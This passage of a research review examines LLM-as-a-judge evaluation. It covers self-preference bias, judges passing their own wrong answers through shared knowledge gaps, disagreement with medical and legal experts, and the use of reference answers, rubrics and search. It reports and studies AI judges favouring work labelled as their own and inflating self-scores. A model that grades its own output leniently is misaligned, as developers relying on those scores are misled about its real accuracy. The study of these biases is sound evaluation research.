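The difference for programming is large and is what the authorship explanation predicts. But the judges' claims don't measure recognition alone. A judge might claim a program as its own because the program looks right, then pass it for the same reason. That would produce the same figures even if authorship had no effect on the verdict.

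To test familiarity, they sorted all outputs by their perplexity for each judge and compared the judge's own outputs with other models' outputs in the most familiar quarter, where perplexity was lowest. If familiarity were the whole cause, the ratio in that quarter should be close to 1. It was 1.48 for programming (interval 1.10–2.61), 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for formatting instructions, so familiarity does not seem to explain the programming result. However, a quarter of the outputs is a broad group, and a judge's own text may still be more familiar than the rest of it. The less familiar quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs for a useful comparison.

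### True and false author labels

The most direct test of authorship is to change only the label. Chae and colleagues did this with the ten models that had judged unlabelled selections of story elements. For each judge, they chose 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had earlier scored nearly equally. The judge then rated each selection twice on a seven-point scale, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as the work of another language model, so half of the labels were false.

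The label alone produced the 0.4-point difference described earlier. The true author made almost no difference, as expected, because Chae and colleagues had chosen pairs with nearly equal scores.

Six of the ten judges rated work higher when it was labelled as their own, and lower when it was labelled as another model's, than when it had no label. Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, of 0.28 points, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease, of 0.34. Some of the apparent self-preference may therefore come from judges lowering their ratings for work labelled as another model's.

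A second experiment used 90 research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. A general bias toward their own work would not make judges rate it as less feasible, so the label may instead trigger associations about what a model's own ideas are like.

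Chae and colleagues also argue against familiarity as the cause. Each model chose story elements in a recognisable way, and a simple program could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A judge's own selections should therefore have been the most familiar to it, yet the judges showed no clear preference for their own selections when these were unlabelled. This is evidence against a preference for familiar choices, but not against a preference for familiar wording, because every selection used the same ready-made sentences.

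These experiments show that a judge can respond to authorship when the prompt reveals it. They do not show that a judge detects authorship on its own, so they cannot explain GPT-5's lenience towards its own unlabelled programs. They matter most when a model grades its answer in the conversation that produced it, because the format marks the answer as the model's own. Leaving author labels out of the template takes no extra work, but Chae and colleagues say researchers still have to establish how reliably this removes the bias.

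### Reasoning before the verdict

If a judge overlooks an error because it gives its verdict too quickly, making it reason first should help. Chen and colleagues found that it did, but Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test and found no consistent benefit. The table shows how often four judges voted for their own wrong answers to maths problems.

| Judge | Chen: verdict only | Chen: reasoning first | Roytburg: verdict only | Roytburg: reasoning first |
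|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 21.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 49.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 35.7% | 45.9% |

These rates are from before any control was applied, so the disagreement is not just about how to define self-preference. For Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning removed two thirds of the harmful votes in one study and hardly any in the other. The studies average over opponents differently, and Roytburg and colleagues use the judge's probabilities while Chen and colleagues use its final verdicts. Neither difference obviously explains a gap this large.

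The results change again when the control is applied. For Qwen2.5-14B on maths, having the model reason first raised the excess over another model's wrong answer from −2.8 to 18.4 points. But on the knowledge test the excess fell for all five judges, and across the three tests it fell in 11 of 15 cases. Roytburg and colleagues call the results inconsistent, which is fair, though their figures lean towards a benefit from reasoning. The comparison is also rough, because the two conditions used different numbers of wrong answers (29 and 148 for Qwen2.5-7B on maths).

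Chen and colleagues also tested models trained to reason at length, which had the lowest harmful rates. The version built on Llama voted for 17.6% of its wrong maths answers, compared with 21.2% for Llama 3.3 70B with ordinary reasoning. But these were different models, each judging its own answers, so the reasoning models' errors may have been easier to spot.

Results from more recent judges give little reason to expect that extra reasoning would reduce self-preference much. When Pombal and colleagues varied GPT-5's reasoning effort on formatting instructions, its self-preference ratio stayed between 1.47 and 1.71, with wide intervals.

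Like any second look, reasoning before the verdict is more likely to expose a slip than a gap in the judge's knowledge.

### Comparing one quality at a time

Another remedy is to compare answers on separate criteria, to limit the effect of an overall impression. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that a single familiar feature, such as a way of formatting, can raise a judge's opinion of everything else in an answer. Their template makes the judge choose between two answers five times, on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins at least three is the overall winner. If familiar formatting sways the judge only on clarity and relevance, the other answer can still win on the remaining three.

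To measure the effect, they needed pairs in which neither answer deserved to win. Two models that took no other part in the study scored 2,000 answers to everyday requests, and Yang and colleagues kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They then calculated:

self-preference = rate of choosing own answer − rate of choosing a given answer when neither is the judge's own

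A choice counted only if the judge made it in both orders. The second rate is the baseline, and it accounts for judges whose choices often depend on the order.

Yang and colleagues tried the new template on four of the study's 20 models, each with a strong preference for its own answers. The template reduced that preference by 31.5% on average, and the models remained about as good at identifying clearly better answers. Asking the models for reasoning before the verdict worked less well and in some cases slightly increased the preference.

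Much of the average drop comes from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose preference fell by 69.9%, so the other three models averaged a drop of less than 20%. Yang and colleagues also chose the four models for their high scores, and unusually high scores tend to fall on a second measurement even without a remedy. The result is promising for comparisons, but it may not extend to rubrics, where Pombal and colleagues found slightly more bias when judges assessed one criterion at a time.

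Splitting the verdict into parts, such as a separate score for accuracy, gives the judge no new facts. A model that had wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia would still choose its own answer on accuracy, even with no preference for its own work. Pairs of equally good answers are a good way to test for favouritism, but not for whether a judge can find an error.

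## Why missing subject knowledge misleads a self-score

A judge that shows no favouritism can still approve its own wrong answers, because it may not know that they are wrong. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Judging whether an answer is correct, without a reference answer, requires telling right from wrong on that question.
2. In self-evaluation, the judge and the generator have the same stored knowledge.
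3. A gap in that knowledge that produces an error therefore also hides it.

A model that wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, can check its answer only against that same false fact when it grades itself.

Judges depend heavily on stored knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that they tend to follow it even when the prompt contains a reference answer that contradicts it, and *Task Matters* (2025) reports the same tendency in GPT-4o. But missing knowledge would always mislead a self-score only if the judge had no other way to notice an error and could not recognise a fact that it cannot produce. Both conditions sometimes fail, so missing knowledge only tends to mislead the score, and experiments are needed to measure how strong that tendency is.

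### How accuracy can halve while the self-score barely moves

In this invented example, a model scores its own answers. It passes 95% of its right answers, 90% of the errors that come from gaps in its knowledge, and 20% of its slips, which it can usually recognise on a second look. The model answers 100 questions on a subject it knows well and 100 on a subject it knows poorly.

| Kind of answer | Share passed | Familiar subject: answers | Passed | Unfamiliar subject: answers | Passed |
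|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 95% | 80 | 76 | 40 | 38 |
| Wrong because of a gap | 90% | 10 | 9 | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong because of a slip | 20% | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | | 100 | 87 | 100 | 85 |

True accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, but the self-score (the share of answers the judge passes) falls only from 87% to 85%. The judge passes a right answer with probability 0.95 and a wrong answer caused by a gap with probability 0.90. Each right answer that a gap turns wrong therefore lowers the expected number of passes by 0.05, and 40 such errors lower it by 2. If the 40 extra errors were slips instead, the judge would pass 38 + 9 + 10 = 57 answers, and the drop in the self-score to 57% would be a clear warning.

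Filtering would not solve the problem. The developer sees almost the same pass rate on both subjects, but 76 of the 87 passed answers are right on the familiar subject (87%), compared with only 38 of the 85 on the unfamiliar one (45%).

The result depends mostly on the assumption that the judge passes 90% of the errors that come from knowledge gaps. If it passed only half of them, the self-scores would be 83% and 65%. That 18-point difference would still understate the loss of accuracy, but a developer would notice it.

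### Errors that contradict something

A reader can spot some errors without knowing the subject. If a biography says that an engineer was born in 1850 and finished her first bridge in 1848, a reader who has never heard of her can tell that at least one date is wrong. Proofs are an extreme case, because each step should follow from earlier ones. This may help explain why the verifier in *QED* has a good record on research mathematics.

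A model with no information about the engineer may also give a different birth year on each attempt, so software can repeat the question and flag answers that vary as unreliable. This works less well when the model has learned something false, because it may give the same wrong answer every time.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder such errors are to detect. Models answered each trivia or science question 16 times, once using the most likely tokens and 15 times with some randomness. An error counted as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

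A method that measures variation between answers separated right answers from inconsistent errors well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but scored only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where 0.5 is chance. The low scores follow almost by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of variation. P(True), the probability the model gives to its answer being true, is a fairer test. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.79 for inconsistent errors and 0.66 for self-consistent ones, which is much weaker but still better than chance.

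Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. These models are now old, but if the trend continued in newer ones, self-consistent errors, the kind a strong model is worst at detecting, would make up a larger share of its errors.

However, different models often make different consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. An unrelated judge model might therefore catch many of these errors, but the figure doesn't measure how many, because Llama might also lack the knowledge to answer correctly and might accept Qwen's answer when shown it.

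### Recognising a fact that a model cannot produce

People can often pick out a name from a list that they could not recall unaided. Language models show a similar difference, which *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls the generation-verification gap. When a model has this gap for facts, the conclusion does not follow from the two premises, because the same stored knowledge may be enough to judge an answer but not to write it.

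In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) watched this difference develop. They trained eight small models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, each worded in ten ways. During training, they tested whether each model could state the facts and whether it could accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

In every model family, models learned to recognise facts before they learned to state them. For part of the training, a model could verify facts reliably while producing almost none of them. More training usually closed the gap. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to state the original facts much faster than the ability to recognise them.

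They also tested large commercial models on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which receive very different amounts of coverage. GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time for basketball games from around 2013. When the prompt included a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

If those rates applied to GPT-5.4's own answers, it would pass 40 of every 50 right answers and 6 of every 50 wrong ones. Its self-score would be 46%, close to its true accuracy of 50%, so the shared gap would distort the score only slightly.

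The rates probably don't carry over to self-scoring, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores in this test. A model's own wrong score is one it was likely enough to generate, so it should be harder for the model to reject. A model also needs some exposure to a fact to recognize it. For the events with the least coverage, the models could neither state the facts nor verify them, and more reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve either ability.

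### Answering and judging, model by model and question by question

If the shared-gap argument is right, a model will judge answers badly when it cannot answer the question itself. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 models on 21 tasks, including knowledge questions, maths and writing. Each model answered the questions and judged whether three weaker models' answers were correct.

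Models that answered better generally judged better too, as Chen and colleagues also found. But comparing whole models cannot show whether knowing the answer to a question helps a model judge answers to it. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and gives correct verdicts on 80%, while model B scores 60% on both. Model A is better at both tasks, but it may give correct verdicts on 80% of the questions it can answer and 80% of those it can't, in which case knowing the answer made no difference to its judging.

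Lin and colleagues therefore split the questions by whether the judge had answered them correctly. On MMLU Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the judges' F1 scores for identifying correct answers were 86–91% on questions they had answered correctly but only 33–55% on the others.

A judge with no skill could produce the same pattern, so it is weaker support for the argument than it seems. Weaker models usually fail the questions that the judge fails, so few of the answers to those questions are right. A judge that marked every answer correct would have an F1 of 89% if 80% of the answers were right, and 40% if only 25% were. The real judges did lean towards marking answers correct. On MMLU Pro, the share they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct.

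To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation across individual questions:

r(G, J given A) = (r(G, J) − r(G, A) × r(J, A)) / √((1 − r(G, A)²) × (1 − r(J, A)²))

G records whether the judge's own answer was right, J whether its verdict was right, and A whether the answer it judged was right. The result estimates how strongly answering correctly and judging correctly are associated when the correctness of the judged answer is held fixed.

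The link was weak. Of the 33 correlations that Lin and colleagues report for 11 models on three main datasets, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. On MMLU Pro they ranged from 0.13 to 0.29, so knowing the answer helped only a little.

That is evidence against the simple argument that a judge fails whenever it can't answer the question itself. It is weaker evidence about self-evaluation, because the judges were grading other models' answers. A judge that would wrongly name Sydney as Australia's capital, instead of Canberra, will still correctly reject "Melbourne". But when it grades its own answer of "Sydney", the error that produced the answer also leads it to accept the answer. The link between answering correctly and judging correctly should therefore be stronger in self-evaluation than in these experiments.

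Lin and colleagues also tried giving the judge its own answer to the question as a reference. This raised the correlations by about 0.35 on average, because the accuracy of the judge's verdicts now depended more on whether that answer was right. On MMLU Pro, the method improved judging only for models that answered more than about half the questions correctly. In self-evaluation, the model would be comparing two of its own answers, which could expose a slip but would tend to confirm a false belief.

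### Facts never learned and facts that have changed

A model may never have learned a fact, perhaps because few people wrote about it. Its uncertainty can then signal the gap, as it did for the obscure bridge engineer. But a model that answers cautiously may still judge answers without that caution. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its series, refused most questions about poorly covered facts but did not abstain in the same way when asked to verify an answer.

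Outdated knowledge is harder to notice, because the model may have seen the old fact many times when it was true. Learning the new fact does not always remove the old one. In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed the answer in every training sentence about a fact and continued training. The models then wrote the new answer, but they still accepted both answers as correct. None of the new sentences stated that the old answer was now false, and real news about a change often leaves this out too.

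This failure differs from the one in the shared-gap argument. Here the model gives the current fact when generating an answer, but still marks the outdated one as correct when judging. If it occasionally generates the outdated answer, its own review may not catch the error.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same effect in large models with the weekly US song chart. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the given rank in an adjacent week than at rejecting another song from the top ten. That fits a lingering memory of neighbouring facts, although a near miss may simply be harder to reject than a random error.

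In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested judges on internet standards, numbered technical documents that later ones often replace. The judge saw a question about which document specified something on a given date, and an answer that cited one. In some cases a newer document had replaced the cited one by that date, so the citation was wrong. In matched cases the date was earlier, so the same citation was correct.

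The table shows results from a pilot with 24 replacements, or 48 for Qwen. The score is the percentage of replaced documents the judge caught, minus the percentage of correct earlier citations it rejected as out of date or not yet published. A perfect judge would score 100.

| Judge | Sees only the citation | Sees summaries of both documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 71 |
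| Gemma 4 26B | 12 | 67 |
| Qwen 32B | −38 | −2 |

A judge that sees only the citation must have learned in training that a newer document exists. The summaries did not mention the replacement, but most judges could infer it from the dates and similar wording. Qwen's negative scores reflect a tendency to reject old documents regardless of the date in the question. Without the matched cases, this tendency would have looked like skill at spotting outdated citations.

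Adding incomplete information about what is current can also mislead a judge. In the main experiment, Gemini caught 23 of 24 replaced documents from the summaries alone. When Shah and colleagues added a record that lacked those replacements and listed the documents as in force, Gemini caught only one. An outdated reference answer can cause the opposite error. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) show a judge rejecting a correct answer because the reference list was out of date.

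### Standards that professionals rarely write down

Third, a model may not know what professionals in the field consider a good answer. A psychologist may object that a reply to an anxious patient is too long, too clinical or too quick to suggest a diagnosis, even if every statement in it is true. Guidelines cover some of these judgements, but professionals learn many of them through practice, so a model has less text to learn them from.

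Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared GPT-4, now an old model for a judge, with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For each field, they wrote 25 requests and collected an answer to each from GPT-4o and another from GPT-3.5. The experts and GPT-4 chose the better answer and explained why.

GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60% of the time. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. Random choices between two answers would agree about half the time, so GPT-4's agreement with the experts was roughly midway between chance and the experts' agreement with one another.

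The explanations help show why. GPT-4 often treated more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts preferred short answers that a client could follow. One psychologist liked a brief list of symptoms partly because more information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Experts also objected to harmful or inaccurate advice that GPT-4 did not flag.

In a follow-up, people without professional training agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time in both fields. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers trained the model largely on the preferences of ordinary users. If so, a developer who checks a judge against non-experts could conclude that it works well and miss the errors an expert would see.

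### Telling the judge that it is an expert

Szymanski and colleagues also changed the template to tell GPT-4 to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the experts before and after the change, first on which answer was better overall and then on particular qualities.

| Question | Dietitians: standard prompt | Dietitians: expert persona | Psychologists: standard prompt | Psychologists: expert persona |
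|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational value | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

Overall agreement rose by 4 points in both fields. With 25 comparisons per field, that is probably one extra agreement in each. The figures for particular qualities are even less certain, because each comes from about ten questions, but the fall in agreement on clarity, from 70% to 40%, is large. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the persona may favour technical language, which psychologists don't want in an answer for a client.

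A persona adds no facts, and it relies on the model's own idea of how an expert judges, which may differ from how experts actually judge.

### Whether newer judges agree better with experts

Most of the recent comparisons come from medicine. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether judges could identify answers that left out something a patient needed to know. This is a hard test of subject knowledge because an omission doesn't contradict anything in the text.

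The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra biomedical training. Without a list of points specific to the question, their AUROC for separating complete from incomplete answers was between 0.49 and 0.66. The biomedical model did no better than the general ones. More detailed scales and worked examples led the judges to call more answers incomplete, but hardly improved their ability to tell which ones were.

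Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one example, the clinician faulted the answer for not warning against weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge faulted it for not warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A revision based on the judge's criticism would have left out the warning about weights.

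These results have limits. For one of the two datasets, GPT-4.1 set the standard by applying criteria that clinicians had written, so some of the disagreement may come from GPT-4.1's errors. The judges also did not include any of the strongest models of 2026.

Stronger judges do better when they have a rubric. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 the published scoring criteria from earlier medical studies and compared their scores with physicians'. The table shows the best of the three on each task.

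| Task | Best judge | Judge's agreement with physicians | Physicians' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching cases (NEJM Healer) | Claude | 82% | 77% |
| Emergency department cases | Claude | 91% | 88% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | Gemini | 68% | 67% |
| Published case conferences (NEJM) | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Patient management cases | Claude | 84% | 95% |

The best judge matched the physicians on three of the five tasks, but a developer has to choose a judge in advance, and no single model matched them on all five. On the landmark diagnostic cases, Gemini reached 68%, while GPT-5 reached 30% and Claude 28%. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference on the four tasks where they tested for it, so favouritism is unlikely to explain these failures.

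The physicians seem to have applied standards that the rubrics did not fully express. After Buckley and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 93 physician-scored answers to two landmark cases, its agreement with physicians on that task rose from 46% to 61%. Examples in the prompt did not consistently help across tasks.

Other medical results are similarly mixed:

- *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.47 to 0.71 between judges and physicians on complex reasoning, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians.
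- In tests of replies to users showing signs of psychosis, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.75, according to *aipsy-judge* (2026). The judge had criteria informed by clinicians. The study that ran those tests, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), notes that earlier mental-health judging with broad criteria had agreed very little with human raters.
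- *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians, in which even the best judge reproduced human ratings on only some of eleven criteria.
- All four judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) approved more answers than the stricter of two clinicians did.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compares five LLM judges for a dental hygiene coach and points out that only independent expert grading can show whether the scores reflect expertise.

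*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal body. None passed the written part, and GPT-4o's grades for the written judgments often differed from those of the official examiners. GPT-4o had the official criteria, which awarded up to 30 of 100 points for citing laws that exist, apply and are necessary to the case. A grader needs to know Polish procurement law to apply that criterion, because the criterion doesn't state the law.

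Judges have come closer to experts on some medical tasks, particularly when experts have defined what to look for. It is much less clear whether they have improved without such help. None of these studies uses a current judge to repeat Szymanski and colleagues' comparison. In the closest recent test, DeLucia and colleagues found that judges performed near chance, but those judges were weaker than the best now available.

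## What a reference answer or expert criteria can supply

A person who knows the subject can pass that knowledge to the judge through the template. Suppose the answer gives the cycle of the seasons as exactly 365.25 days. If the template includes a reference answer with the correct figure, about 365.2422 days, the judge can find the error by comparing the two figures, without relying on its own knowledge of the year's length.

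With a reference answer, the judge has to decide whether an answer agrees with another text, not whether it is true. This takes much less knowledge of the subject, but it still takes some skill. The judge has to recognise that "365 days, 5 hours and 49 minutes" agrees with the reference, that an extra detail is not a contradiction, and that a fluent answer may leave out the main point.

Many models can do this kind of matching. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 models compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and gave full, partial or no credit. Three people scored the same answers and agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.80. Half of the models agreed with the people about as well. Mistral Nemo, with only 12 billion parameters, had a kappa of 0.774, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 0.768. Such a small model almost certainly has less stored knowledge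 than Claude, so the result suggests that matching depends little on stored knowledge.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

A reference should help most when the judge could not have answered the question itself. In an experiment with five older models, human experts marked 1,200 answers to questions from general chat and from business and finance. Each model then judged answers with no reference, with its own reference, and with one written by a person.

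Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa with the experts was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on questions it could not. The human-written reference raised these figures to 0.92 and 0.83. In a second set of comparisons, the reference raised kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 on the questions GPT-4o could not answer.

Questions a model gets wrong may be harder to judge, which could explain part of the gap between 0.78 and 0.30. Difficulty cannot explain the rise from 0.30 to 0.83, because the questions were the same and only the reference changed.

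References that GPT-4o wrote itself raised its kappa to 0.86 on questions it could answer but lowered it to 0.16 on questions it could not. A self-written reference therefore does not improve self-evaluation on the questions where improvement is most needed.

However, a person does not have to write the reference from scratch. GPT-4o's references worked nearly as well as human-written ones when people had checked them and kept the correct ones, so the important human contribution was the check. But using a model's own references increased self-preference compared with using none, whereas human-written references reduced it.

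### Criteria from lawyers and financial professionals

A reference answer works best when a question has one right answer. Good legal advice can take many forms, so a rubric written by experts may suit it better.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 tasks in law and finance from 182 professionals, along with 19,356 criteria for grading the answers. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to 10, negative for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. It must cover a single point, have a yes or no answer, and contain all the information the judge needs.

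The last requirement is what moves the knowledge into the template. Consider two invented criteria:

- The answer gives the correct deadline for an appeal.
- The answer states that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days.

A judge needs to know the law to apply some criteria, including one in the Polish procurement exam. For others, it only needs to read the answer.

To choose a judge for the benchmark, Akyürek and colleagues had three models and two experts apply the criteria to answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. The table gives each model's average agreement with the two experts and the experts' agreement with each other. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

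| Judge | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| Expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The two models scored slightly higher on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, but neither difference is large enough to matter. The third model did worse, so expert criteria do not make every model a good judge.

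A kappa of 0.6 also means that two professionals often disagreed on whether an answer met the criteria, even when the criteria were meant to be objective. Expert criteria do not remove self-preference either. Pombal and colleagues found it in judges that used HealthBench's physician-written rubrics.

These results do not show that o4-mini or GPT-4.1 could have written the criteria. The experts had already decided which law applied, which risks mattered and how much each point was worth, so the models only had to find those points in an answer.

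The benchmark's main results suggest that writing the criteria would have been much harder. Among 20 models, the best average score was 0.51 out of 1 in finance and 0.50 in law. These scores don't measure knowledge alone, because a model may leave out a point it knows, perhaps to keep an answer short. But a model that omits a point when advising a client may well omit it when writing a rubric.

### An official answer on fire safety

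Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested a judge that had an official answer. They collected 876 questions sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, with the agency's replies. One person asked whether an open corridor counts towards a building's floor area. The answer affects which fire equipment the building needs, and finding it requires following a reference from the fire-safety rules to the building rules.

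GPT-4o answered the questions and also graded the answers, so this was self-evaluation with a reference. The template contained the question, the agency's official reply and the model's answer, with instructions to write 1 if the answer was factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to that reply, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers also graded GPT-4o's answers, using the official replies and the relevant law. The table shows the share of answers in each category.

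| Judge's verdict | People marked it correct | People marked it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with the people on 88.3% of the answers, which implies a kappa of about 0.74. The two people had a kappa of 0.88 with each other.

The judge, a model grading its own work against an official answer, was more likely to fail a good answer than to pass a bad one. People marked 72.0% of the answers as correct, and the judge rejected 15% of those (10.8 / 72.0). It passed about 3% (0.9 / 28.0) of the answers that people marked as incorrect.

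A reference answer or expert criteria could change a self-score a great deal. In the invented example of a familiar and an unfamiliar subject, true accuracies of 80% and 40% produced self-scores of 87% and 85%. If the judge had this information and passed 85% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, the self-scores would be about 69% and 36%. Both would be too low, but the difference between the subjects would be obvious.

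The 88.3% measures how well GPT-4o compared answers with the official replies, not whether it could have written those replies itself. When GPT-4o answered without any documents, only 24.5% of its answers passed the same grading, which suggests that it usually couldn't have. When it had the exact legal texts it needed, 59.0% passed. Both figures are probably somewhat low because the judge was strict.

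The people who checked the judge were not fire-safety specialists either. They could grade reliably because they had the agency's reply and the law in front of them. But both they and the judge treated the agency's reply as correct, so their agreement cannot reveal an error in it.

### When the reference contradicts the judge

A reference helps only if the judge follows it. To test whether judges do, *Judging Against the Reference* replaced correct references with wrong ones. Each judge saw one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The instructions were to grade against the reference provided, so the judge should have accepted whichever answer matched that reference.

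When the reference is wrong, the possible results are easy to interpret:

- A judge that always follows the reference accepts the matching answer and rejects the other, for an accuracy of 100%.
- A judge that always follows its own correct knowledge does the opposite, for an accuracy of 0%.
- A judge that rejects both answers has an accuracy of 50%.

In the random version of the test, the replacement was an unrelated answer of the same general type, such as another person's name. In the plausible version, it was a believable wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on science questions for five of the 13 judges.

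| Judge | Random test: right reference | Random test: wrong reference | Plausible test: right reference | Plausible test: wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

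Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell by almost 60 percentage points in the random test, and GPT-4o's fell by almost 49. They often rejected answers that matched the reference. The cause seems to be the judge's stored knowledge, because accuracy hardly changed when the replacement was a wrong answer that agreed with that knowledge. The effect was also stronger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which models probably learn less firmly.

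The paper presents this as a fundamental limitation of model judges and argues that greater capacity does not remove it. Its own figures do not support such a general claim. The problem was severe in several older models, but GPT-5, the strongest model tested and no longer new, lost less than 3 points on each of the four sets of questions in both versions of the test. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B also lost far less than the ordinary version.

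Changing the prompt was less effective than changing the model. Firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss in the random science test from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased that loss to 66.2 points, but reduced the loss in the plausible test from 22.0 to 17.8. When the reference was absurd, reasoning apparently gave GPT-4o more opportunity to use its existing knowledge.

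The random test probably overstates the danger for self-evaluation, because real references are rarely absurd. But a similar conflict arises when a model answers wrongly because its stored knowledge is false, since the correct reference contradicts that knowledge. If the model relies on its stored knowledge instead of the reference when it judges the answer, it will miss the error that the reference was meant to catch. A developer can test for this by including cases in which the reference is known to contradict the model.

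### Searching for evidence

Writing a reference for every question is expensive, so a developer may let the judge look for evidence instead. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave judges a web-search tool. The tool splits an answer into separate claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and checks it against search results. A model then uses the findings to choose between two answers.

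The test used pairs of long factual answers, and the researchers had planted errors in one answer of each pair. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose the better answer 63% of the time without search and 81% with it. With a more detailed prompt that also asked the model to write its own answer, the figures were 78% and 80%.

Most of the improvement thus came from a better template, without any new evidence. GPT-4o evidently had the knowledge to detect many of the planted errors but did not use it under the simple prompt. Search should help more where the model lacks the knowledge, though this experiment did not isolate such cases.

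Search also leaves the model to split the answer into the right claims, choose the right search terms and decide whether a page supports a claim. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the model to judge the search results. The results may also be out of date. Chae, Yeom and colleagues note that search engines often still ranked pages about South Korea's old fire-safety code highest after a 2022 reform replaced it with two new codes.

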